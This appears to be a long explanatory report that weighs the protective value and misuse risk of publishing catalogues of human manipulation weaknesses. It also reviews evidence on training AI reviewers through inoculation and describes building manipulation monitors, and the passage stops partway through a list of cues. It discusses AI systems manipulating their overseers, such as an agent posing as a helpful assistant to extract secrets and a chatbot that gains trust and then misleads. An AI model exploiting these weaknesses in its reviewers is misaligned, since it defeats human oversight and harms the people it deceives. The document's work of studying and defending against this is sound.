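# Publishing catalogues of human manipulation vulnerabilities: protection and misuse

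## What these catalogues contain and why publishing them is disputed

A catalogue of manipulation vulnerabilities lists the regular features of human judgement and emotion that a manipulator can exploit, such as deference to authority, the wish to return a favour or haste under a deadline. Many catalogues also list the techniques used to exploit them. Psychologists, fraud researchers and security engineers have compiled these lists for decades, usually to help people protect themselves or the systems they run. A newer reason is the supervision of artificial intelligence. AI systems can influence the people who check and approve their actions, and preparing those people requires knowing where their judgement tends to fail.

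Anyone can read a public list, though, including swindlers and propagandists. A company that builds language models (programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of it) may also include the list in its collection. Even people who compile catalogues have not settled whether the protection is worth the risk.

The Cognitive Attack Taxonomy, an online catalogue of ways to manipulate people and machines, has a brief entry called *Authority-Deference to* that is a good example of the form. It describes a tendency to comply with authority figures, usually legal or expert ones, and rates the tendency "Well-Established". It adds that a social engineer, someone who breaks into systems by manipulating people rather than software, can exploit the tendency by posing as such a figure. The fields for mechanism, examples and references are empty.

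Suppose someone who reviews an AI system's outputs or actions reads this page. The next time a request comes with the claim that the legal department has already cleared it, she can name the pull she feels and has a reason to call the legal department. A scammer who reads the same page learns that posing as a policeman or an expert works, which he very likely knew already. The page may also end up in pretraining data, the large body of text from which a language model first learns, before its developers tune it for use. It would then be one more passage linking the look of authority with compliance, alongside any detective novels, fraud warnings and psychology textbooks already in the data. Whether it changes the finished model's behavior would have to be tested, because nobody can tell from the page alone.

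### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition. Robert Noggle surveys the candidates in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which he revised in March 2026. He starts with an invented pair, Irving and Tonya. Irving wants Tonya to do one thing, she plans to do another, his reasons have failed to move her and he is unwilling to use force. Noggle lists ten things Irving might try instead, among them charm, guilt, nagging, exaggeration and making Tonya doubt her own judgement. (The list is, incidentally, a small public catalogue of manipulation in its own right.)

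Most theories hold that manipulation bypasses reason, is a kind of trickery, or is a kind of pressure, but each has trouble accounting for some of Irving's ten tactics. If "bypassing reason" means what people imagine hypnosis and subliminal advertising to do, none of the ten qualifies, because Tonya keeps deliberating throughout. If it means hidden influence, gaslighting qualifies but a guilt trip often does not, because the target usually notices it. If it means any influence that is not strictly rational, then dressing up for a job interview is manipulation. Trickery fits Iago, who plants false suspicions in Othello, but not a teenager nagging for a phone, while pressure fits the teenager but not Iago. Some philosophers, including Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen, have concluded that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions will ever cover the word.

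For judging catalogues, it is enough to define manipulation as influence that works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning. The words "or weakening" reflect a view, which Noggle traces through Jason Hanna and others, that manipulation can make deliberation worse without bypassing it. They also let the definition cover guilt trips, which "bypassing" alone would exclude. Some borderline cases remain unclear. For practical purposes, it seems right to follow Anne Barnhill's advice, which Noggle reports, to find the specific feature of an influence that provoked the complaint and ask whether influence of that sort is a problem.

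Manipulation differs from rational persuasion, which offers reasons and evidence, and from coercion, which interferes with a person's options. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz observed that manipulation leaves those options alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". Deception induces a false belief. It overlaps with manipulation, but the two are not the same, since a group of friends can pressure someone into smoking without lying.

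Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler gave the name "nudges" to subtle, non-coercive influences that steer people towards better choices, such as placing fruit at eye level in a cafeteria. Some nudges only make information easier to understand. Others work through the same biases that a manipulator would use, and philosophers disagree about which of these count as manipulation. A list of biases can therefore help both public health officials and con artists influence people's choices.

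AI systems are also hard to fit into many accounts of manipulation, which require the manipulator to intend something. Noggle imagines an algorithm that tries variations of a website and keeps those that increase some target behaviour. Without intending anything, it could settle on influences that anyone would call manipulative if a person used them. Philosophers have variously answered that manipulation needs no intent, that such a system manipulates only in a looser sense, or that the fault lies in a lack of care about how the influence works. Human oversight does not depend on settling this question, because a reviewer who approves something she should have refused has made the same mistake whether or not the system had any intent.

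### Weaknesses, techniques and how much an entry gives away

A vulnerability is a regular feature of human judgement or emotion that a manipulator can exploit. The Cognitive Attack Taxonomy prefers the term "potentialities for misuse", because it considers "vulnerability" a misleading word that suggests a defect. It gives the example of the norm of reciprocity. People who receive a kindness feel they should return it, and human society could hardly function if they didn't, but a manipulator can use the same norm by giving a gift to extract something larger. The taxonomy compares this to file encryption, which protects a computer's owner until a criminal encrypts the files and keeps the key.

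The taxonomy splits its entries into vulnerabilities, exploits (the mechanisms that act on vulnerabilities) and what it calls TTPs, for tactics, techniques, tools and procedures. Its editors compare the vulnerability to a threaded hole, the exploit to the bolt that fits it and the TTP to the wrench. In one of their milder examples, the vulnerability is people's liking for youthful features. The exploit is a display of large eyes and a large head, which would have no effect without that liking. An engineer applies the TTP by designing a cute robot to lower suspicion.

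Publishing the weaknesses without the techniques is hard in practice, at least when the technique is obvious. Deference to authority has its own page as a vulnerability, and the Cognitive Attack Taxonomy's *Authority* lists the matching exploit, adopting the persona of someone in authority. But the vulnerability page already includes a warning about impersonation, so someone who read only that page would still learn the exploit.

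The amount of detail in an entry is a better guide to what a reader can do with it. To compare catalogues, this report sorts entries into four levels of detail, a division that none of the catalogues uses. A mild example, the effect of wording on medical choices, illustrates each level.

1. A named weakness. The entry states that people judge the same outcome differently depending on how someone words it.
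2. A measured weakness. The entry adds a comparison: patients who hear that an operation has a 90% survival rate choose it more often than patients who hear that it has a 10% fatality rate. (Noggle, who uses the example in discussing nudges, writes only that "some evidence suggests" this.) A complete entry would also give the size of the difference and say which patients it held for.
3. A usable procedure. The entry contains enough instruction, in wording, order and timing, for a reader to carry the manipulation out.
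4. A fitted procedure. The entry adapts the instructions to a particular group, such as the members of one profession or people in one kind of distress.

A catalogue entry changes most when it goes from measuring a weakness to giving the reader a procedure for using it. Fitting that procedure to a particular group is worse in a different way, because some people are more exposed than others. Noggle suggests that financial, social or emotional desperation makes people more open to pressure, and that a lack of social and political power probably does too. A procedure fitted to such a group concentrates the harm on the people least able to absorb it.

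### Three catalogues

The oldest of the well-known modern lists comes from the psychologist Robert Cialdini's book *Influence: Science and Practice*, first published in 1985. Cialdini did undercover field research among salespeople and other professional persuaders and reduced what he saw to a handful of principles, including reciprocation, authority, scarcity, commitment and consistency, and social proof (taking other people's behaviour as a guide to one's own). He wrote for the general public. The principles are named weaknesses, but accounts of how salespeople apply them are closer to usable procedures.

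Stajano and Wilson (2011), in *Understanding Scam Victims*, came at the subject from fraud. Frank Stajano is a computer scientist at Cambridge, and Paul Wilson is a conjuror and an expert on cheating who, with Alexis Conran, researched the commonest scams in Britain for the BBC series *The Real Hustle*. With a third presenter, Jess Clement, they staged hundreds of these scams on unsuspecting members of the public in front of hidden cameras, then gave the victims their money back and asked for consent to show the film. From this material Stajano and Wilson extracted seven principles:

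- distraction: people absorbed in what interests them do not notice what else is happening;
- social compliance: society trains people not to question authority;
- herd: suspicious people relax when everyone around them seems to share the risk;
- dishonesty: victims who have done something illicit themselves are afraid to report the fraud;
- kindness: most people want to help;
- need and greed: a person's desires tell the fraudster what to offer;
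- time: people under time pressure reason less.

They acknowledge that their evidence came from a television show, not a controlled experiment, so the principles name weaknesses without giving effect sizes. They also consider the exact list unimportant, since other researchers have arrived at slightly different ones, and they found substantial agreement with Cialdini and with a 2009 study of postal scams by Lea and colleagues. They write mainly for engineers who design secure systems. They argue that victims fall for scams because they are human, not because they are gullible, so a designer who blames the users has misunderstood the job. The article goes beyond naming weaknesses in a sidebar that narrates five scams from beginning to end. A determined reader could use these as procedures, although millions of television viewers had already had the same opportunity.

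The largest of the three is the Cognitive Attack Taxonomy. Matthew Canham, a former FBI supervisory special agent who founded the non-profit Cognitive Security Institute, announced its public release at a security conference in August 2024. According to the abstract of his talk, BSides Las Vegas' *Hacking Things That Think* (2024), it had over 350 entries and was growing, and it covered attacks on people, other animals and AI systems. Canham offered it to researchers and threat analysts, who try to anticipate attacks on an organisation. The index, Cognitive Attack Taxonomy's *All pages*, lists textbook biases such as anchoring, Cialdini's principles, varieties of phishing, and dark patterns, which are website designs that trick users into choices they would not otherwise make.

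Every entry follows the same form. It gives a name, a short description, an identifying number, and a "layer" that shows whether the attack works through software, an individual, an organisation or the law. It also gives the attack's scale, from one attacker facing one target up to the operations of states, along with a category, a mechanism, factors that strengthen or weaken the effect, a hypothetical use, a documented case and references. The closest thing to a measurement is a rating called "level of maturity", which runs from theoretical to well-established. It is only a rough measure, because the upper ratings mix evidence that a technique works with evidence that criminals use it, and the form has no field for effect size.

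The form also has no field for countermeasures, which is odd in a catalogue for defenders. MITRE, an American non-profit, includes one in its widely used catalogue of attacks on computer systems, though its advice can be thin. For exploiting a sense of obligation, it recommends regular security training for employees.

Entries in the Cognitive Attack Taxonomy vary widely in how much detail they give an attacker. The entry on deference to authority names a weakness and gives only a hint of technique. *Need & Greed Attack* has the same name and nearly the same psychological content as one of Stajano and Wilson's principles, but they described what makes victims vulnerable, while the entry describes an attacker who collects information on the target's desires and then uses it. *Coalition Wedge*, on splitting alliances, is much more detailed, with several methods, links to seven related entries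 and a worked use against one type of alliance. That puts it somewhere between a usable and a fitted procedure. A single verdict on whether the taxonomy is safe to publish would have to cover all of these entries.

A 2026 draft of version 2.0 of the Cognitive Attack Taxonomy rearranges the field into four new layers: the physical structure that thinking runs on, internal processing, networks of trust, and formal policy. Each layer applies to people, AI systems and organisations. The draft now places authority under trust, and its examples include a fraudster posing as a chief executive and a user telling an AI model that he is an administrator. The editors call the catalogue "non-exhaustive" and "living", so the number of entries will presumably keep rising. Other people are building new catalogues too. In *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Security*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026)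 recommended a five-level scheme by K. Melton as important and well worth reading.

### Why oversight depends on the reviewer

Human oversight means people checking, approving, correcting or stopping what an AI system does. It is a common safeguard against AI systems that make mistakes or pursue the wrong aims, but it helps only if the overseers say no when they should. This is hard because they often have less time than the task needs, and much of what they know about a proposed action may come from the system that proposed it.

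A person's judgement can fail even when no one is manipulating them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, describes the best-known failure, automation bias, which is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system. Its recorded harms range from false legal accusations to deaths. CSET argues more broadly that safe use depends on the AI system and its operators together, so improving the system alone leaves part of the problem unsolved.

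The draft Cognitive Attack Taxonomy describes another weakness that affects reviewers: observers miss rare signals far more often than the rarity alone would explain. This applies to a reviewer who sees a thousand harmless actions for every bad one, and better automated filtering makes the bad ones rarer still. A manipulative AI system could target these ordinary lapses. The taxonomy already has an entry, the *Evil Eve Attack*, for an AI agent that poses as a helpful assistant or therapist to extract secrets. Its editors rate the attack as a proof of concept, meaning that nobody has yet documented it outside a test.

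A catalogue can help here even if training turns out not to. Stajano and Wilson draw lessons for designing procedures as well as for the people who follow them. An organisation that expects its staff to check orders must let them challenge authority, and one that expects obedience should not hold them liable when they obey an impostor. For decisions under time pressure, they point to the military, which uses fixed protocols for dangerous moments, such as challenging a stranger at a checkpoint, so that people still do some step-by-step checking when rushed. An AI laboratory could adopt similar protocols without teaching any reviewer a list of biases.

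### The argument over publication

A catalogue can help in two ways. Reviewers can study it to learn to recognise when a person or an AI system is manipulating them. Researchers can also use its entries to build evaluations, which test whether an AI model manipulates people, and monitors, which are automated systems (usually AI models themselves) that flag suspect behaviour in another system's outputs. Google DeepMind's list of manipulative cues, which are observable signs such as an appeal to guilt or false urgency, serves this second purpose.

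Publishing a catalogue can also cause harm in two ways. Someone can use it to manipulate people more successfully. Or it can enter pretraining data and make a model better at manipulation, or more likely to attempt it, even if no malicious person reads the catalogue.

Knowledge of human weakness has always been dual use, meaning that it can serve both protective and harmful purposes. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, observes that science and technology have given us more insight into human vulnerabilities and more ways to exploit them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of danger an information hazard, a risk of harm that arises from the spread of true information. The danger in a catalogue comes from its accurate parts, because a manipulator can use them.

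The Cognitive Attack Taxonomy discusses whether to publish such techniques under the heading "dark knowledge", and favours publishing. It argues that people intent on evil will learn the techniques anyway, while a public that knows them can see an attack coming. The first argument implies that publication gives misusers little marginal uplift, meaning extra success beyond what they could achieve with material already available. This is surely right for deference to authority, which is also covered by MITRE's *Influence Perception of Authority*, in another public catalogue, and was described by Cialdini in 1985. Fraudsters were posing as officials long before anyone wrote about it. The argument is less obviously right for the taxonomy's longer entries.

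The two halves of the argument are also in tension. If the material is so easy to find that publishing it gives attackers nothing, defenders could have found it too, so publishing also helps them less. The argument can still work, but only if attackers are more likely than defenders to find the material on their own. Perhaps manipulators search for techniques because their living depends on it, while most potential victims never look until someone shows them a list. That is plausible, but worth measuring.

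The editors' own history of the subject suggests otherwise. They describe how the "pick-up artists" of the early 2000s, men who traded methods for seducing women on internet message boards, compared notes and, "most importantly", built up a glossary of named techniques. By the editors' account, the techniques were not especially new. The community gained names for them and a way to share them, which a catalogue also provides. This is an anecdote, with no figures on anyone's success, but it is a reason to doubt that organising material is harmless merely because the material is familiar.

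Commenters on Schneier's post worried about power and consent. One wrote that whoever maps the part of the mind that acts before reasoning "gets power over behavior". Another pointed out that testing people for such weaknesses, even to fix them, risks becoming manipulation itself. That concern also applies to training reviewers with realistic examples.

BSides Las Vegas published an abstract for Canham's talk launching the catalogue. It describes a planned closing demonstration in which an AI system would use the taxonomy to assess a target's vulnerabilities, pick an exploit, select techniques and launch a simulated attack, all without human direction. Canham presented this as a way to test an organisation's defences, and the abstract reports no results. But if such a system works even moderately well, a misuser no longer needs the catalogue to contain procedures tailored to a particular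 target, because the system can produce them from the named weaknesses and a description of the target.

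## Training human reviewers to recognise manipulation

The European Union's AI Act already addresses at least one weakness from these catalogues, automation bias, which is the only cognitive bias it names. Article 14 covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a class that includes many systems for biometrics, employment and critical infrastructure. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a company that supplies such a system must enable the people overseeing it to understand what it can do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The company must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias.

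The duty does not apply yet. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed most of the high-risk obligations, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 as the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Organisations that use these systems have a matching duty under the European Commission's *Article 26* to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

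Awareness is a modest goal, because an overseer can know that people trust machines too much and still approve the next recommendation without reading it. Article 14 does not specify how to create that awareness or how to check that it changes decisions. It also doesn't mention manipulation, so anyone writing a course for reviewers has to look elsewhere for evidence, most of which comes from research on misinformation and phishing.

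### From a catalogue entry to a better decision

To teach reviewers about deference to authority, a course writer has to turn the catalogue entry into a sign they can look for, such as a claim that someone senior has already approved the request. A reviewer has to learn the sign and then notice it unprompted, perhaps three weeks later and two hundred requests into her day. She then has to act on it, for example by calling the senior person, even though approving the request would be quicker.

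Training can fail at each of these four steps, and the losses compound. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, only 41% of manipulative requests would end in a better decision. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why reviewers can do well on a course's quiz and still change little about how they work.

Training can go wrong in the choice of which signs of manipulation to teach. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a catalogue from data instead of picking techniques by hand. They took 214,646 claims in 51 languages that professional fact-checkers had reviewed, had a language model label the persuasion tactics in each, and sorted some 28,000 labels into 48 strategies and then 13 groups. Six of the groups are Cialdini's principles of persuasion. Appeals to authority and appeals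 to emotion were the most common, each appearing in about 65% of the claims.

Being common doesn't make them good warning signs. Fact-checkers mostly review doubtful claims (they rated more than three quarters of the claims in this database false or misleading), so the count shows how often false claims appeal to authority, but not how much less often true ones do. A doctor citing a clinical guideline also appeals to authority. Reviewers need a sign that appears much more often in manipulative messages than in honest ones, and none of the catalogues in the previous section records that comparison. Guo and colleagues addressed the problem by adding to their lesson a short reminder that a persuasion strategy does not by itself make a claim false.

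### What inoculation teaches

The best-studied way of teaching such signs is inoculation, also called prebunking. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in the 1960s by analogy with vaccination: exposure to a weakened persuasive attack should prepare people to resist a real one. An inoculation consists of a warning that someone may try to mislead you and a mild example with its refutation. Researchers first inoculated people against particular arguments, but more recently they have taught the techniques behind many arguments, which makes the newer work relevant to catalogues.

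*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) describes five animated videos that the researchers made with Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Each lasts a minute and a half and uses harmless jokes, including a clip from *Family Guy*, to illustrate one manipulation technique. In five experiments, 5,416 Americans watched either one of these videos or a video about freezer burn, then rated ten invented social media posts. Each post was randomly either manipulative or a neutral version on the same subject. Participants said whether it used the technique, whether they trusted it and whether they would share it.

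The table gives the improvement in telling manipulative posts from neutral ones, measured in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium).

| Video | Recognising the technique | Judging trustworthiness | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherence | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
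| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The simple average effect across the five videos falls from 0.50 for recognition to 0.21 for trust and 0.17 for sharing, and sharing was measured only by what people said they would do. A sixth experiment, a year later, retested the emotional-language video and found larger effects on all three measures (0.67, 0.44 and 0.34), so there is little doubt that the videos teach something. But a reviewer's job is closer to what the trust and sharing measures test than to recognition.

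Four of the five videos also made people more confident in their judgements of manipulative posts. This is welcome if their judgement improved as much, but otherwise the added confidence may make a reviewer slower to ask for a second opinion.

Roozenbeek and colleagues then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube. About 967,000 people watched for at least 30 seconds, at a cost of roughly five cents a view. Within a day, YouTube asked some of them to name the manipulation technique in a single headline. Across 22,632 answers from both groups, viewers did about 5% better than a control group who had seen no video. The effect size was 0.09, just under the 0.10 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect that would matter. Half of the viewers who answered did so more than 18 hours after the video, which is a harder test than one straight afterwards, but the effects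 of a workplace course have to last for months.

The YouTube test also could not measure false alarms. The researchers could ask each person only one question and wanted to measure recognition, so every headline contained a manipulation technique. Someone who saw emotional language everywhere after watching the video about it would still have answered correctly.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

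This is the main objection to inoculation, and it matters even more for reviewers than for social media users. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates two ways a reviewer's flags can change. Flagging a manipulative message is a hit, and flagging an honest one is a false alarm. The figures below are made up.

| Reviewer | Hits per 100 manipulative messages | False alarms per 100 honest messages | Discrimination (*d′*) |
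|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 20 | 1.1 |
| More suspicious | 80 | 40 | 1.1 |
| More discerning | 80 | 20 | 1.7 |

The second and third reviewers catch the same number of manipulative messages, so a test without honest messages would give them the same score. But the second has only lowered her threshold for flagging, which is a change in response bias. The third is better at distinguishing manipulative messages from honest ones, an ability researchers call discernment or discrimination.

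The last column measures this as *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Before training, *d′* is 0.25 − (−0.84), or about 1.1. For the suspicious reviewer it is 0.84 − (−0.25), also about 1.1. The formula assumes that the apparent suspiciousness of each kind of message follows a normal curve, and that the two curves are equally wide.

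Manipulation is presumably rare in a reviewer's queue, and this makes false alarms expensive. If 10 requests in 1,000 are manipulative, the discerning reviewer catches 8 and wrongly flags 198. The suspicious one also catches 8 and wrongly flags 396. Her colleagues would soon learn to ignore her, or she would learn to stop flagging. (Some suspicion may still be worth buying. If one missed request could do enormous damage, an employer might accept hundreds of extra checks to catch two more, but it doesn't need a course in psychology to do that. It can just tell people to check more.)

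Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, applied this kind of analysis to two popular inoculation games. In *Bad News*, which takes about 15 minutes, the player produces fake news and gains followers by using six techniques, including impersonation and conspiracy theories. *Go Viral!* is a five-minute version about COVID-19. Earlier studies had reported that players trusted fake news less after playing, but some left ratings of true news out of the main analysis or did not report them at all.

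The reanalysis covered data from five papers. It measured discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC), which is roughly the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In one experiment with 96 players, AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.75, which could easily be chance, while the players' tendency to call things false rose clearly. In another, with 58 players, AUC stayed at 0.88 and that tendency rose sharply. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham conclude that, when the true and fake items were comparable, the games made people more sceptical of all news. They add that rejecting the truth can do more damage than believing a falsehood, as in vaccine refusal.

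Their results are slightly less uniform than their title suggests. In the largest dataset, with 13,564 players, AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.91. They call this gain almost negligible, and the shift in response bias was more than twice as large. *Go Viral!* players also improved in one experiment, from 0.86 to 0.89, but the control group improved nearly as much without playing. Four independent teams have since repeated one of the *Bad News* experiments with more true items, and belief in true posts fell almost as much as belief in false ones.

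Defenders of inoculation have answered with a larger analysis, *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026), which used the same theory to reanalyse 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They report that both games and videos improved discrimination, and that participants did not become more suspicious overall. Two of the five authors, Stephan Lewandowsky and Sander van der Linden, also worked on the videos, while the sceptical findings on the games come from outside that group. An independent analysis of all the data would therefore be useful, though the overlap is no reason to dismiss the result.

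The question remains open for the games. The videos look safer, because their original experiments included neutral posts and the 2023 critique did not cover the videos. Other experiments suggest that the games work better with practice and feedback, mainly because players get better at recognising real news. It therefore seems sensible for reviewer training to include plenty of honest requests in the exercises and to tell reviewers when they have wrongly flagged one.

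### Recognising a technique and acting on it

Reviewers who can distinguish manipulative from ordinary content in a test must also do so when nobody prompts them. Most inoculation studies ask participants directly whether a post is manipulative, which is itself a strong hint. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, point out that success on such questions may not carry over to noticing a technique spontaneously. When they tested inoculation in a social media feed, it had limited effect.

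Learning to recognise manipulation may also fail to improve reviewers' judgement. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defending users against manipulative chatbots, cites five studies (7,286 participants) by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues. Inoculation against emotional manipulation made people better at identifying it, but no better at telling true from false unless they were also reminded to consider whether the content was true (an accuracy prompt). Many true statements use emotional language, so noticing emotional pressure is not enough to judge whether a message is true or should be acted on.

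The experiment by Guo and colleagues comes closest to testing what happens when someone reads a catalogue. They randomly assigned 749 American adults to one of five conditions: no briefing, an accuracy prompt, the list of 13 strategy groups, the reminder that persuasion is not proof of falsehood, or both the list and the reminder. People who got the list also learned how common each strategy group was and which ones tended to appear together, and they practised on three claims with feedback. Everyone then rated the believability of 20 claims on a seven-point scale. Seven of the claims were true, and 13 were falsehoods written by a language model.

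On average, the full briefing widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.39). On a secondary measure, the chance of rating a true claim above a false one rose from 76% to 80%, which only just reached significance without a correction for multiple tests.

The briefing seemed to help more when people knew little about the subject. On topics they called unfamiliar, the gap widened by 0.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80), compared with 0.04 on familiar topics. Guo and colleagues had registered this comparison in advance, so it deserves more weight than a pattern found afterwards. However, participants reported their familiarity only after the briefing. More people also dropped out of the briefings that contained the list (15% against 8%), so those who stayed may have been more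 motivated.

Average belief in true claims was almost identical across all five groups, at 5.08 or 5.09, so there was no sign of general cynicism. This suggests that training need not make reviewers too suspicious, at least when the lesson is short and people take the test straight away.

But few people seem to have used the list consciously. When they explained their ratings of false claims, participants with the full briefing named one of the taught strategies 4.1% of the time, against 1.3% for those with no briefing. Participants may have noticed the techniques without writing them down, or they may have already begun to forget the list a few minutes after reading it.

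Unfamiliar claims matter most for oversight, since a reviewer often has to judge work she could not easily have done herself. A gain of 0.4 points on a seven-point scale is small, though, and its lower bound is close to zero. The same briefing widened a language model's gap by 1.29 points, which suggests such a list may be more useful to automated monitors than to people.

### Training that has to survive at work

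Researchers in other fields have spent longer trying to make training last. Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested games and videos about common biases, such as looking for evidence that confirms what one already thinks. A single session reduced these biases, and some of the benefit remained at a follow-up test a couple of months later. The games, which gave players practice and personal feedback, generally worked better than the videos.

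In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (since corrected), Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) gave business students a debiasing game either before or after a case exercise that the students had no reason to connect with it. Students who played the game first were less likely to choose the inferior solution that fitted their first hypothesis. This is encouraging for reviewers because nobody told the students to watch for bias in the exercise. However, the exercise did not test them against a manipulator, who can adapt to the person being targeted.

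Phishing, in which a fraudster sends a message to trick people into opening a link or giving up a password, does involve an opponent. Employers can also test resistance to it by sending harmless imitations and counting who falls for them. Such tests suggest that training helps little. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain et al., 2022) followed employees of a large company for over a year. The usual exercise, in which anyone who falls for a simulated attack sees a training page, did not make them more resistant and may have made them more likely to fall for the next one. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho et al., 2025) reported a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system, in which trained employees did only slightly better than untrained ones.

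These employees had other work to do, as will reviewers under time pressure. But reviewers might pay more attention to their training, because judging requests is their whole job, whereas reading email interrupts a nurse's work. Counting on that would be optimistic, which is another reason to build checks into the procedure as well.

*Cognitive Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence* (Aydin, 2025) summarises a randomised trial of "Think-First, Verify-Always", a three-minute lesson designed for security decisions that involve AI. It teaches people to reason independently before responding and to check critical information. Among 151 participants, those who took the lesson scored 65.3%, against 57.4% for the rest. The difference is 7.9 percentage points, or a relative gain of about 14%, though Aydin describes it as a 7.9% improvement.

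The effect is medium-sized (*d* = 0.52) and unlikely to be chance, which is impressive for a three-minute lesson, but it comes from a single small trial. The largest gains were in ethical reasoning, which may not be the same skill as resisting manipulation, and an overall score does not separate hits from false alarms. The lesson's two habits do not depend on a list of weaknesses, which is its most interesting feature for anyone deciding what to publish.

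### Conversations with AI systems

Nearly all of this evidence concerns static messages such as posts, headlines and emails. As *AI Watchdog* points out, a conversation mixes manipulative turns with helpful ones, and the user has to respond while it is still going on. Nobody knows whether prebunking also works in this setting. A chatbot that has been right about ten things has also gained some of the user's trust by the time it misleads them about the eleventh, and it can do so without any single sentence looking suspicious. *AI Watchdog* therefore treats the best time to help users as a question for experiments, and considers support during the conversation as an alternative to a lesson beforehand.

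*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) is more hopeful. It argues that people need to experience how AI systems fail, not just be told about it. It relies partly on a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, which found that inoculation also protects against arguments the lesson didn't cover. If this "umbrella protection" extended to conversations, a course would not need to cover every trick an AI system might invent. But the argument is theoretical, and its evidence comes from other settings.

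These trials tested members of the public, students, and employees with other work to do, not people whose job is to review AI systems. No participant had to approve or refuse an AI agent's actions for hours at a time, in a setting where manipulation was rare and refusals had significant downsides. A direct test would not be hard to design. An AI company could hide a few manipulative requests among many honest ones in its reviewers' queues, train half of the reviewers, and count both hits and false alarms some weeks later. Until someone runs such a test, the claim that catalogues make reviewers better at their job is a reasonable guess.

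### How much detail a lesson needs

The successful lessons disclosed very little. The inoculation videos named a technique, explained why it misleads and illustrated it with a joke. In terms of the four levels of detail, that is a named weakness with a mild example. Guo and colleagues added figures on how common each strategy is. Measured weaknesses like these are probably more useful to the course designer, who has to decide what to leave out, than to the reviewer taking the course.

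Inoculation games reveal more than the videos, since the player practises manipulating an imaginary audience. But one such game, *Bad News*, simplifies the techniques into a set of choices and does not teach players to write a persuasive message from scratch. The evidence that it improves discernment is also more disputed than the evidence for the videos. No trial has directly compared lessons at different levels of detail, so reviewers might learn something from realistic procedures that they cannot learn from mild examples.

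The best argument for including more detail is that it would make practice more realistic. A reviewer who has seen only exaggerated examples might miss a polished request that fits her own work, and the debiasing games suggest that practice with feedback helps. But an employer can write realistic exercises for its own staff and keep them private. A public catalogue that lists the weaknesses, with their measured sizes where available, already contains as much detail as any of the successful lessons used.

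## Building AI evaluations and monitors from a catalogue

A language model, unlike a human reviewer, can check ten thousand messages against the same list of techniques without getting bored. Developers can therefore also turn a catalogue into evaluations, usually run before a model's release, and monitors, run afterwards. Both depend on an AI judge, a language model instructed to decide whether a message contains a particular kind of manipulation.

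### From catalogue entry to count

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, did much of the groundwork for these evaluations and monitors in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They mapped the psychological mechanisms through which a text-generating AI system can persuade people, warned that the map was only a starting point, and suggested using language models to classify manipulative text. They also separated two kinds of harm, either of which an evaluation can measure. The process of manipulation harms people by degrading their ability to decide for themselves, whatever they decide. The outcome may harm them too, for example if they make a bad investment.

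Turning such a map into a number takes six steps, illustrated here with time pressure, one of Stajano and Wilson's seven principles.

1. Choose the entries. Time pressure is a good candidate because it leaves traces in text. A reviewer's tiredness at the end of a shift is also a weakness, but a judge that reads only messages cannot see it.
2. Turn each entry into an observable cue. Here the cue is false urgency: pressing someone to decide by stressing a deadline or a shortage.
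3. Label examples. People read real or simulated messages and mark the ones that contain the cue.
4. Build the judge. Developers give a language model the definition and a few labelled examples, or train it on a larger number.
5. Check the judge against people, using messages it has not seen.
6. Count. The developers run the model they are testing through many conversations and report how often the judge finds the cue.

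The second step is harder than it looks because a judge may not be able to tell from a message alone whether its claim is false. Suppose an AI agent asks a reviewer to approve a software update within ten minutes, before a maintenance window closes. The message would read the same whether the deadline was real or invented, so a judge would need the maintenance schedule to check. Exaggerated dangers and promises that nobody can keep present the same difficulty.

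### The Google DeepMind study

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, followed these steps and then added the expensive part, which was to find out whether the manipulation worked on real people. They chose eight cues from the 2024 map after consulting academics in psychology, sociology, political science and economics:

- appeals to guilt: making people feel that they have acted wrongly, or would do so by not acting;
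- appeals to fear: exaggerating real dangers or inventing new ones;
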